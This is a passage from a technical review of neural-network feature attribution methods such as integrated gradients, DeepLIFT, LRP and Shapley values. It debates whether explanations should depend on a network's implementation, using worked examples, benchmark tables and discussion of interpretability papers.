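They also compared the methods on BERT, a 12-layer transformer, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. They used short texts from the SST dataset and longer ones from IMDB. Besides measuring the correlation with leave-one-out, they ran a deletion test that compares removing the lowest-scoring words first with removing the highest-scoring words first. A larger gap between the two results means that the method separated important from unimportant words better.

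| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP, but on IMDB there was almost no difference. You et al. attribute the gap to how AttnLRP handles the softmax. When all the match scores are equal, the softmax still gives every word the same positive weight, so AttnLRP spreads relevance over words that may have no effect. AttnLRP's rule also relies on slopes at the input, so it can miss the large effect of removing a word altogether. Using CP-LRP's treatment in only the last six layers raised the correlation on SST from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly higher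 than using it in all twelve.

Leave-one-out is a questionable standard here because it counts joint effects more than once. On IMDB, both versions of LRP beat leave-one-out in the deletion test, which removed 16 word pieces at a time. This fits the finding by Ancona and colleagues that leave-one-out does worse for groups of features.

Integrated gradients did worst by both measures, and its negative deletion gap on IMDB means that its ranking of the words was worse than an uninformative one. So a method that satisfies implementation invariance did clearly worse than two that are not guaranteed to satisfy it. The result covers only one architecture and one kind of task, but it weakens any argument that infers better explanations directly from the axiom.

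### Rewriting networks into a standard form

Defenders of LRP can keep the method by canonising the network first, which means rewriting it into a standard form that computes the same function. Two equivalent networks then get the same LRP scores if they have the same standard form.

You and colleagues report that Guillemot and colleagues (2020) and Yeom and colleagues (2021) did this for batch normalisation. After training, a batch normalisation layer shifts and rescales each signal by fixed amounts. It can therefore merge with the weighted sum before it, because the result is still a weighted sum, with different weights and a different bias.

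Suppose a unit computes x₁ − 2x₂, the next layer adds 3, and the input is (1, 1). The total is −1 after the first step and 2 after the second. Under the basic rule, which assigns the bias a share of the relevance, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores −2 whether or not we merge the two steps into one.

Some versions of LRP share relevance only among positive terms, and in these the merger changes the score of x₁. With separate steps, the second layer has the terms −1 and 3, so all the relevance goes to the bias and x₁ scores 0. After the merger, the terms are 1, −2 and 3, so x₁ gets a quarter of the relevance, or 0.5.

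Merging layers works well for convolutional image networks, where batch normalisation is common. Transformers generally use layer normalisation, whose scale depends on the input, so no fixed set of weights can absorb it. You et al. suggest, by analogy, treating a larger block of attention as a single unit, but have not developed a method for doing so.

A more basic difficulty with canonisation is that someone has to justify the choice of standard form. A program could rewrite f as g, or g as f, and either would make DeepLIFT consistent across the two networks. But the scores would be (2, −1) under one convention and (1.5, −0.5) under the other, and nothing in DeepLIFT favours either. The same problem applies to x₁·x₂·x₃, unless we treat it as one three-way product and split the relevance in three, which gives each factor 8, as integrated gradients does.

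### What the 2017 experiments showed

Shrikumar and colleagues also tested DeepLIFT experimentally. In the digit test from the previous section, which erased pixels to turn one digit into another, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule did better than integrated gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation. DeepLIFT did worse with the Rescale rule than with RevealCancel, so this result doesn't support the Rescale rule, which the 2017 counterexample refutes and which Ancona and colleagues found to be close to integrated gradients.

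In the DNA experiment from the previous section, each sequence had 200 letters and up to three copies of each pattern, named GATA1 and TAL1 after their proteins. The network predicted whether each sequence contained both patterns, whether it contained GATA1, and whether it contained TAL1. The researchers knew which patterns each sequence contained, so they knew what the network should be using.

When the task is to detect both patterns together, a good method should credit each of them. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less. Using DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layer, near the output, corrected this.

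In the convolutional layers, which scan the sequence for short patterns, RevealCancel added noise. Suppose the total inside a ReLU is −1 at the reference, and the actual input pushes it up by 2 and down by 1.5. The total becomes −0.5, so the unit is off in both cases. The Rescale rule scores both pushes as zero. RevealCancel gives them +0.5 and −0.5, because the upward push alone would have switched the unit on. If the unit is a pattern detector that found no match, those scores are noise. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore preferred the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer.

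The developers ran these tests themselves almost a decade ago, on small networks and partly on artificial data. Their more lasting result is the practice of choosing rules by layer. Kundaje Lab's software uses the mixed version by default for genomics, but it used RevealCancel throughout for the digits. The choice of rule depends on what each layer does, so moving a calculation from a convolutional layer to a fully connected one would change the rule that applies to it, and possibly the scores, even if the network's output stayed the same for every input.

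## Does an explanation describe the function or the network?

DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because the scores depend on each network's internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a defect. It could also be an advantage for someone who wants to know how a network reaches its answer, since networks that work differently would get different explanations.

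### The case for the function

Sundararajan and colleagues gave two reasons for requiring implementation invariance. Attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't refer to the network's wiring, and training can reach different weights for the same function. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends integrated gradients to interactions between features, adds that without this axiom the scores may reflect unimportant details of the model's structure instead of its decision surface (how the output varies with the input).

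*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a case in which a network's structure plainly isn't important to the explanation, though a critic could reply that it may be in others. The researchers used an image network, VGG19, in a setting where some regions of the picture have no connection to the output they were explaining. They added a layer with units whose contributions cancel exactly, which left the function unchanged. When they then applied a version of LRP that shares relevance only among positive terms, nearly all of the attribution moved to the disconnected regions.

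The same effect occurs with two features. Let F = x₁, and let a network compute it as h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = x₁ + 100x₂ and h₂ = 100x₂. The positive-only rule gives all the relevance to h₁, because h₂ enters with a minus sign. At the input (1, 1), h₁ passes 100/101 of that relevance, or about 99%, to x₂, although x₂ has no effect on the output.

More generally, if two networks return the same output for every input, then any change to the input affects both outputs in the same way. So if a method scores a feature differently in the two networks, the difference cannot help anyone predict their outputs.

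This argument assumes that the scores should describe outputs. Lundstrom and colleagues note that one could widen the definition of an attribution method to also take the implementation into account. They choose not to, but others could.

### The case for the network

The opposing view is strongest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers there often replace a layer with a transcoder, a substitute trained to predict the layer's output from its input with only a few units active at a time. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that the substitute may produce the right outputs by a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. He describes the note as very preliminary.

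Olah's toy layer returns the absolute value of each input, which two ReLUs can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on varied data finds almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a unit that responds to that point and reproduces its output. The original layer has no such unit, so anyone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised the point.

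This is weaker evidence against implementation invariance than it looks, because the layer and the transcoder are not functionally equivalent. Their derivatives differ at the repeated point, so their outputs must differ nearby. Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference by penalising mismatched derivatives during training, and the memorising unit disappeared when he tried it. Derivatives depend only on the function, and Olah favours them partly because reordering or rescaling the units changes the weights but not the result. So he also wants to ignore some differences in implementation.

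*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) gives a cleaner example using addition on a clock with p hours, where 3 + 4 = 2 if p = 5. Two systems answer all p² possible questions with identical probabilities, so implementation invariance requires the same explanation for both. One stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, and the other applies a single rule to every pair. Changing one stored answer affects only one question, whereas changing the shared rule affects all of them.

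Lžičař measures the difference by counting the independent ways in which small changes to each system can alter its predictions. There are p²(p − 1) for the table and p − 1 for the rule, or 100 and 4 when p = 5. Someone who wants to correct a single wrong answer needs to know which system she has, and she can't learn this from an attribution that depends only on the function.

Work on large language models faces the same problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a test that only compares outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms whose outputs always match in testing. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example using a toy model that takes true/false inputs and whose workings the researchers knew. Their substitute for the model rewrote a computation with several successive steps as a sum of single-step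 ones. It matched the model's outputs but obscured how the model computed them.

A better check is to intervene on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses an experiment in which researchers used a substitute to find an internal feature for Texas, then replaced that feature with one for California in the original model. The model changed its answer to "Sacramento". If the substitute had misrepresented the computation, the predicted effect would probably not have appeared.

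### Describing the network also requires choices

A full description of a network is useless as an explanation, though it may seem more objective than a description of the function because all the weights are there to inspect. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and how it implements that algorithm. Every network has a trivial explanation at the implementation level, which is a record of every calculation it performed on the input. The record is accurate, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and implementation invariance leaves out everything except the function.

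Describing the algorithm a network implements is a compromise between describing its function and describing the network itself, but a network may not have just one algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers the case where any translation between a network's internal states and an algorithm's variables is allowed. Under fairly minimal conditions, such as that the network solves the task and is large enough, it then implements every algorithm for that task. We therefore have to restrict which translations are allowed before we can meaningfully speak of "the network's algorithm".

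The ambiguity also arises in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites findings that one network can contain several circuits that reproduce its behaviour without error, and that several algorithms can match its internal workings. The number of valid explanations grows sharply with model size. The paper's own experiments suggest that the problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

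Lžičař's count also depends on a choice. He trained an ordinary network on clock addition with p = 5. There are 100 independent ways to change its predictions if all its weights may vary, as for the lookup table, but only 4 if the changes must respect the shared rule. Untrained networks gave the same counts, so the counts don't show what a network has learned. Lžičař accepts this and says that a researcher must specify the permitted changes in advance.

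Implementation invariance has a similar limitation. Two networks are equivalent if they agree on every input, but someone first has to decide what the inputs are. The scores also depend on choices made in the attribution method. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds a diagram of which features cause which others, and a model that predicts each feature from its causes. A gene that the network never uses can then get credit for its effect on one that it does use. This method satisfies implementation invariance only under conditions on the diagram and the model, since two equivalent networks explained with different diagrams can get different scores. In ordinary integrated gradients, using different baselines or numerical forms of the inputs can also give equivalent networks different scores.

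### Shifted inputs

For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, the integrated gradients scores are (3, 3). Suppose the first feature is instead recorded as z₁ = x₁ + 1, and the network subtracts the 1 before multiplying, so it computes (z₁ − 1)·x₂. The input is then (3, 3), and the output is still 6.

With an all-zero baseline, the path is (3α, 3α). The derivative for z₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 along the path, so z₁ scores 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The derivative for x₂ is z₁ − 1, which averages 0.5, so x₂ scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The scores have changed from (3, 3) to (4.5, 1.5), although the output for every case is unchanged. If we move the baseline to (1, 0), the point that now represents x₁ = 0, the scores return to (3, 3).

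The two networks return different outputs when given the same numbers, so they are not functionally equivalent and there is no violation of implementation invariance. But to a user who thinks of the input as the underlying quantity, they are the same model with a different data format.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* tested this on handwritten digits. One network received pixels between 0 and 1. The other received the same pixels with 1 subtracted, and had different first-layer biases to compensate. Both reached 98.3% accuracy. Gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical heat maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients gave different maps when the baseline was all zeros, but identical maps when it was a black image, because the value for black shifted with the data.

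A black baseline doesn't protect against every shift. The researchers also added a different constant to each pixel, so that the constants formed a hand-drawn cat, and limited the change to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. With either baseline, integrated gradients then produced a cat as the explanation for a digit. Adding the same cat to the baseline would have removed it from the explanation, but a user who didn't know about the shift would have no reason to do this.

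The researchers concluded that attribution methods should also satisfy an axiom called input invariance, which requires that a change to the input that doesn't affect the model must not affect the explanation. A method that takes the baseline as given cannot guarantee this, so in practice whoever chooses the baseline has to ensure it.

### Words and genotypes

For a text network, "input" can mean the words or the numbers in their embeddings. Integrated gradients requires inputs that vary continuously, so it works on the embeddings, and users usually add up the scores within each word. But the network learns its table of embeddings, and two networks can give the same output for every sentence even if their tables differ.

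Some differences between embedding tables don't change a word's total score. Suppose the second network doubles one embedding coordinate and halves it before using it. The coordinate's change from the baseline doubles and the derivative halves, so its score stays the same. More generally, if the second network applies a reversible linear mixing to the coordinates and the next layer undoes it, the scores of individual coordinates can change, but each word's total stays the same, provided the baseline is zero.

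Shifting the embeddings can change the integrated-gradients scores even when the network's output for every sentence stays the same. Suppose a two-word sentence has the one-number embeddings 2 and 3, and the network multiplies them. With a zero baseline, each word scores 3. A second network adds 1 to every entry in the embedding table and subtracts it again before multiplying. Its embeddings are 3 and 4, and the scores become 3 and 2. They add up to 5 instead of 6 because the second network outputs (−1)·(−1) = 1 at the zero baseline. If the baseline were the embedding of an actual word, it would shift too, and the scores would stay the same.

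Moving the baseline isn't enough when the change is curved. Suppose the second network stores the first word as the square of its number, 4 instead of 2, and takes the square root before multiplying. Zero is still zero, but the scores change from (3, 3) to (2, 4) because a straight line in the new numbers is a curve in the old ones. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list affine scale invariance among the axioms that single out integrated gradients. It means that stretching or shifting a feature doesn't change the scores if the baseline moves too. This doesn't extend to squares or logarithms, so explaining a credit model in terms of income can give different scores from explaining it in terms of log income.

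Whether this violates implementation invariance depends on what counts as the input. If the inputs are words, the embedding table is part of the implementation, and integrated gradients violates the axiom. If the inputs are embeddings, the two networks are different functions, so the axiom does not apply.

Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, explain a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and genetic variants. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network has an embedding for each of these values but none for values in between, such as 0.5. A straight line between genotypes therefore passes through points where the network has no output and no gradient. The path has to run through embeddings instead, and they route it through the genotypes of people in their training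 data. They concede that their method does not preserve implementation invariance, because networks that compute the same function with different embeddings can get different scores, and they say that embedding-space methods in general share this limitation.

Their method is more robust than this suggests. Its baseline is a real person's genotype, so shifting, stretching or linearly mixing the embeddings doesn't change the scores if the next layer undoes the transformation. The remaining problem is that two networks that agree on every genotype can behave differently between genotypes, and the path passes through those intermediate points. Niwarthana and colleagues found that gradients in regions without data were large and variable.

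A method that uses only outputs for real words or real genotypes avoids the issue. Leave-one-out and Shapley values use only such outputs if they replace each word with another word. Someone then has to choose the replacement word, which serves as the baseline.

### Networks that agree only on realistic inputs

Equivalent networks must agree on every input, including ones that never occur, such as pictures of random noise. Users normally care about realistic inputs. Two networks that agree on all of those can still have very different explanations, and someone could arrange this deliberately.

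*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that decides on loans using gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, scaled to a similar size. Its raw score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, which discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 × income. It can add 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the raw score without changing any applicant's score, because that term is always zero.

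For a man with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4, gradient times input gives these scores:

| Feature | Original classifier | Altered classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Taxes | 0 | −400 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The raw score is linear, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same numbers. In the altered classifier, gender looks negligible beside income and taxes, yet every applicant gets the same decision as before. Both columns satisfy completeness, and each is correct for its own function. The altered classifier's score would change a lot if taxes changed and income didn't.

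An auditor has two ways to uncover the discrimination. She can add the scores for income and taxes, which gives 0.1 in both cases, but she has to know that the two are linked. Or she can change only the applicant's gender, which lowers the raw score by 1.8 in both classifiers.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose realistic inputs vary in only d directions within D dimensions. Then for any classifier and any chosen target, there is another classifier that agrees with the first on all realistic inputs but has a gradient close to the target. The mean squared error is at most d/D once the values are suitably scaled, or 0.01 for pictures with 10,000 pixels that vary in 100 directions. The theorem also covers gradient times input and a form of LRP. Training fixes how the network responds along the data, but the gradient also includes the many more directions that lead away from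 the data.

They propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data. For the loan example this gives about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both classifiers, so the manipulation no longer works. But taxes now get a non-zero score in the original classifier, which violates Sensitivity(b) because that classifier doesn't use them.

We cannot strengthen implementation invariance to cover functions that agree only on realistic inputs without giving up sensitivity(b) or completeness. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and compare F = x₁ with G = x₂ at the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). F and G agree on all realistic inputs, so the stronger axiom requires the same scores for both. Sensitivity(b) requires a score of zero for x₂ in F and for x₁ in G, so both inputs must score zero in both functions. But completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1.

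### Ties and the slope at zero

Even when two networks agree on every input, the software may not give them equal scores. Consider

F = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

When x₁ is larger, the first ReLU adds the difference, and when x₂ is larger, the second subtracts it, so F always equals x₁. At the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the correct scores are (1, 0). But x₁ equals x₂ along the whole line between these points, so both ReLUs receive zero. Software that sets their slope there to 0 computes the gradient from the first term alone and returns (0, 1). These scores still add up to 1, but they give all the credit to x₂, which has no effect on F.

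The earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) had a similar problem, but there the function itself has a crease along the line, so integrated gradients is undefined. Here the function is smooth and only the implementation has creases. The theorem that integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance applies, but the program still violates that invariance.

Setting the slope at zero to ½ would correct this example, because the two ReLUs would then contribute ½ each to the score of x₁. But no single value works for every network. If we pass the output of the first ReLU through another ReLU, the function doesn't change, but the two slopes of ½ multiply along that path. The score of x₁ becomes ½ × ½ + ½ = ¾, and x₂ gets the remaining ¼.

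Moving the input slightly off the tie is a better remedy. At (1.01, 1) the program correctly gives (1.01, 0), and at (1, 1.01) it gives (1, 0). These errors occur only when weights cancel exactly, so they are more likely in networks built by hand or compiled from a program than in trained ones.

### What could settle the dispute

Equivalent networks give the same output for every input, so experiments on inputs and outputs cannot settle whether scores should depend on wiring. Supporters of wiring-dependent scores would have to show that the scores predict something else, such as the effect of deleting a unit, editing a weight or continuing training. The 2017 pair f and g does not provide this evidence, because deleting the bias or either inner unit from both networks leaves them equivalent to each other, although DeepLIFT's Rescale rule scored the original networks' features differently.

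Lžičař's experiments suggest what a fair test might look like. He used a compiler to build small transformers whose internal steps he knew, then removed a step and recorded how the output changed. He checked how well different pairs of internal directions accounted for the change, fitting each pair on some sequences and testing it on others. The compiler's own pair had essentially no error, and every incorrect named pair had a relative error of at least 0.67, but the best of 500 random pairs had a relative error of 0.009. When he let each pair mix its two directions freely, the test no longer identified the right pair in three of the four cases. The result depended on which interventions he allowed, even though he knew the right answer in advance.

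The rest of the disagreement is about what people want to know. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it means asking which axioms one prefers. That goes too far for the LRP example that gave 99% of the relevance to a feature with no effect, which describes neither the function nor the network well. It fits the lookup table and the shared rule better, since they give the same answers but work differently.

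Sundararajan and colleagues write in their conclusion that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network". A woman refused a loan wants to know which of her details counted against her, and the network's internal workings have no bearing on that. An engineer who has to remove discrimination from the network must also know where in it to make the change.

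## Do the axioms pick out good explanations?

Someone who only wants to explain a network's function can accept implementation invariance, but she still needs to know whether methods that meet the axioms give good explanations. Some critics think the axioms are too weak because useless methods can meet them, while others think they are too strong because they push every method towards gradient times input.

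### A useless method that meets the axioms

An attribution method could split the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), equally among the features that differ from the baseline and on which F depends, and give every other feature zero. For F = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the output rises by 4, so the scores are (2, 2).

This equal-split method meets all four axioms from the second section:

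- **Completeness.** The equal shares add up to the whole change. If there are no features to share it, the output cannot have changed, so all the scores are correctly zero.
- **Sensitivity(a).** If only one feature differs and the outputs differ, F must depend on that feature, which therefore gets the whole change.
- **Sensitivity(b).** A feature on which F does not depend gets zero by construction.
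- **Implementation invariance.** The method uses only the outputs and the fact of whether F depends on a feature. Both are the same for equivalent networks.

It also treats interchangeable features alike, as the symmetry condition requires, but its explanations are nearly worthless. A trained image classifier usually depends at least slightly on every pixel, so against a black baseline every non-black pixel gets the same score, whatever the picture shows. For 3x₁ + 0.001·x₂ at (1, 1), the method gives half the credit to x₂.

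Equal split violates only one of the 2017 paper's conditions, linearity. It gives the function x₁ the scores (1, 0) and the function x₂ the scores (0, 1), so linearity requires (3, 1) for 3x₁ + x₂, but equal split gives (2, 2).

Linearity therefore matters a great deal, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue for it only briefly in their 2017 paper, saying that they would like the attribution scores to preserve any linearity within the network. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a model that averages the outputs of several others, whose attribution scores should then be the average of theirs. The condition also suits raw class scores, which are usually weighted sums of the units in the last hidden layer. It puts little constraint on the attribution scores for class probabilities, which are not weighted sums of anything in the network.

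### Which division is right when features interact?

Sensitivity(b), completeness and linearity together determine the scores for any model whose features do not interact. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves the single-feature case. If F depends on only one feature, Sensitivity(b) gives all the others a score of zero, so completeness gives the whole change in F to the one it depends on. Linearity extends this to any sum of one-feature functions. For example, the scores for x₁² + 5x₂ at (2, 1) with a zero baseline must be (4, 5).

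When features interact, many divisions remain possible. Suppose a workshop's output is min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the number of workers and x₂ the number of machines. It has one worker and three machines, so the output is 1, and the baseline is an empty workshop. Three methods that meet linearity and the four axioms divide this output differently:

| Method | Worker | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
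| Shapley value, averaging over both orders | ½ | ½ |
| Adding features in a fixed order, workers first | 0 | 1 |

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the number of workers is always smaller than the number of machines, so integrated gradients gives the worker all the credit. If we add the worker first, the output stays at 0 until we add the machines, so the machines get all the credit. If we add the machines first, the worker gets it all. The Shapley value averages these two results.

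Weighted averages of the two orders can produce any division between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate a corrected version of the 2017 theorem that explains why. For smooth functions, a method meets completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and one further condition exactly when it is an average of path methods whose paths never reverse a feature's direction. The further condition is that no feature gets a negative score if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. Symmetry does not narrow the choice here either, because it applies only when the two features have equal values.

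Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between (1, 0) and (½, ½) subjective, but it is easier once we know what the scores are for. If the owner wants to increase output, she should hire a second worker, and (1, 0) points to the right input. If she wants to divide the profit between whoever supplied the labour and whoever supplied the machines, (½, ½) seems fairer, because neither could have produced anything alone. The scores from integrated gradients also jump at a tie, which is a drawback. At (1, 1.01) it gives all the credit to x₁, and at (1.01, 1) it gives all the credit to x₂, while the Shapley value stays close to (½, ½).

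### Do the axioms force gradient times input?

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* argues that completeness, Sensitivity(b) and linearity are too restrictive. Its main evidence is a theorem that any method meeting all three gives gradient times input plus a remainder, which is small when the model is nearly linear.

The first part of the proof replaces the model with its best linear approximation at some point x₀:

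F(z) = F(x₀) + ∇F(x₀)·(z − x₀) + R(z)

Here ∇F(x₀) is the gradient at x₀, and R(z) is the error of the approximation. By linearity, we can compute attributions for each part separately and add the results. The constant contributes nothing, and the linear part contributes the i-th component of the gradient times xᵢ − x′ᵢ to feature i, since it is a sum of one-feature functions. The rest of the total is the method's attribution for R.

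The second part bounds that attribution under three assumptions:

- All features lie between 0 and 1.
- The model has continuous second derivatives.
- The method is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that if the outputs of two models never differ by more than some amount, their scores differ by at most L times that amount, for some fixed L.

With d features and a maximum curvature M (the greatest rate at which the gradient changes with distance), the combined size of the remainder scores is at most L·d·M/2.

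For F = x² with baseline 0 and input 1, completeness requires a score of 1 and gradient times input gives 2, so the remainder is −1. Here M is 2, d is 1, and L is 2 because the score is the difference between two outputs. The bound is therefore 2, and the remainder's magnitude of 1 is within it.

The theorem supports the gradient at the baseline just as well as the gradient at the input, because x₀ can be any point. It therefore gives gradient times input no special status. In this example, the gradient at the baseline is 0, which gives a score of 0 and a remainder of 1.

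It also does not cover integrated gradients, which violates the Lipschitz assumption. Adding 0.01·sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes its output by at most 0.01. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ equals x₂, so the gradient of the added term is always (10, −10) and the scores change by 10 and −10. Faster oscillations make these changes as large as we like, so no fixed L is enough. Shapley values with a fixed baseline do meet the assumption, because they are averages of differences between outputs.

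A similar conclusion follows directly for integrated gradients. If the curvature is small, the gradient hardly changes between the baseline and the input, so its average along the line between them is close to its value at the input.

ReLU networks are harder to handle because their second derivatives do not exist at the creases. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* suggests rounding off the creases and letting the rounded network approach the original. But the curvature grows as the creases sharpen, so the bound grows without limit and becomes uninformative. In the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, slightly rounding the crease leaves integrated gradients near 1 and gradient times input near 0.

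The theorem therefore shows that methods meeting the three axioms agree when a model is nearly linear, as most attribution methods do anyway. It does not show that they share the faults of gradient times input on strongly curved models, and the paper says only that the connection may allow those faults to carry over.

The paper's own proposal keeps linearity and drops the other two axioms. It assigns scores to functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then builds other models as sums of these functions. In the simplest two-feature version, the score of x₁ is the average output over all values of x₂ between 0 and 1, with x₁ held fixed. For F = x₁ at (0.2, 0.9), the scores are then 0.2 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The larger score goes to x₂ even though F ignores it, an error Sensitivity(b) is meant to prevent. Users can choose other scores for the box functions, but then they need some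 principle for choosing them.

### Tests with features that should not matter

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), tested experimentally whether methods behave as the axioms require. They argue that a proof can overlook a condition, and that software can differ from the formula the proof is about.

They started with an image of random noise and a classifier trained on ImageNet. They froze the network and adjusted a patch of pixels until it produced a high score for some class A. They then added a second patch that produced a high score for another class, B. They adjusted this patch so that adding or removing it barely changed the score for A, whether or not the first patch was there. An explanation of the score for A should attribute none of it to the second patch. They generated 1,000 such images and measured how much of the attribution fell on the second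 patch.

They also ran two tests of whether an explanation changes with the class. In one, each class had its own patch, and they measured how much the explanations for the two classes overlapped. In the other, the image had a single patch that affected only class A, and they measured how strongly the explanations for A and B correlated. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

| Method | Patch with no effect | Two patches, two classes | One patch, two classes |
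|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 |
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 |

Extremal perturbation looks for the smallest region of the image that preserves the prediction. GradCAM combines the activity of a convolutional layer with gradients to make a coarse heat map. Its scores depend on which layer is used, so it violates implementation invariance, yet it did better than integrated gradients in all three tests.

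These results do not refute the proof that integrated gradients satisfies Sensitivity(b). Khakzar and colleagues could not make the second patch completely inert, and adding or removing patches still changed the output by about 7% on average, so Sensitivity(b) does not apply to that patch.

There is also a difference between the axiom and the property they tested. Their patch has no effect when it is fully present or fully absent, but integrated gradients also uses images in which it is faint. Consider

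F = x₁ + x₁(1 − x₁)·x₂

with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). When x₁ is 0 or 1, the second term vanishes, so switching x₂ between 0 and 1 never matters. The Shapley value of x₂ is therefore 0. But on the line between the two points, the derivative with respect to x₂ is α(1 − α), which averages ⅙, so integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of ⅙ and x₁ a score of ⅚. Since F does depend on x₂ at intermediate values, this does not violate Sensitivity(b).

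Even so, users probably don't want an explanation of class A to highlight a patch that has almost no effect on that class. The tests show that a method can keep its mathematical guarantees and still produce a misleading heat map. However, they used artificial patches on noise, so the problem may be larger or smaller on photographs.

### Predicting what a small change will do

The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues are a more serious problem for the axioms, because completeness itself causes the failure. As the section on plain gradients explained, a user who sees only the scores may do no better than guess whether the output rises or falls with a feature. We can measure her accuracy by two success rates, one on the rising model where she does worst and one on the falling model where she does worst. A coin flip gives ½ and ½, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. Bilodeau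 and colleagues prove that with a complete and linear method, the two rates can never add up to more than 1.

"Linear" has a special meaning here. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method must give each feature the score it would get for its own function alone. If the method is also complete, then for a model that uses only one feature, that feature's score equals the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

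The earlier example paired a rising and a falling function that both score 1, and such a pair exists for any score. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and the output near the input is x/2. A ReLU network can take almost any path between the two points, so the output at 0 could be 0, 1 or 11, which gives scores of 1, 0 and −10. The same three scores are possible if the output near the input is 2 − x/2, which falls. So a user can't tell from the score whether the output rises or falls near the input without knowing something else about the model.

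A theorem about the worst case might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider average performance on a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They find that at x = 1 the score and the slope have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time. For example, let n be 2, and let the baseline be 0.87 or −0.87 with equal probability. If a = 1, the output is rising at x = 1, but the score is about −0.76. Over all values of a, the signs disagree about 31% of the time. The proposition as printed leaves out a condition, that the baseline values average zero. With a single baseline of 0.9 and n = 2, the signs would disagree only about 1% of the time.

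They then ran experiments on three image datasets and five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines. For each dataset they trained 10 networks and explained 20 test examples. As ground truth, they moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then tested whether each method could predict if raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

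Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. For integrated gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally did better than one with every feature at zero. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than chance on some tabular tasks, but they were also close to random guessing on the image datasets.

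The experiments therefore support the gradient over complete methods only for some simple models, and on images they favour neither. The image test also used 10 individual pixels per image, and a single pixel may have too little effect for any method to predict.

### Can the axioms be defended?

Defenders can reply that the axioms rule out errors of the method but do not certify that an explanation is useful. This fits the original purpose of Sundararajan and colleagues, which was to separate a method's errors from the model's. If a method satisfies Sensitivity(b) and highlights an odd-looking pixel, the user at least knows that the function depends on that pixel somewhere.

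This is a good answer to the equal-split method and the patch tests. Nobody has to accept a method just because it meets the axioms, and a patch that should not matter can still affect the function.

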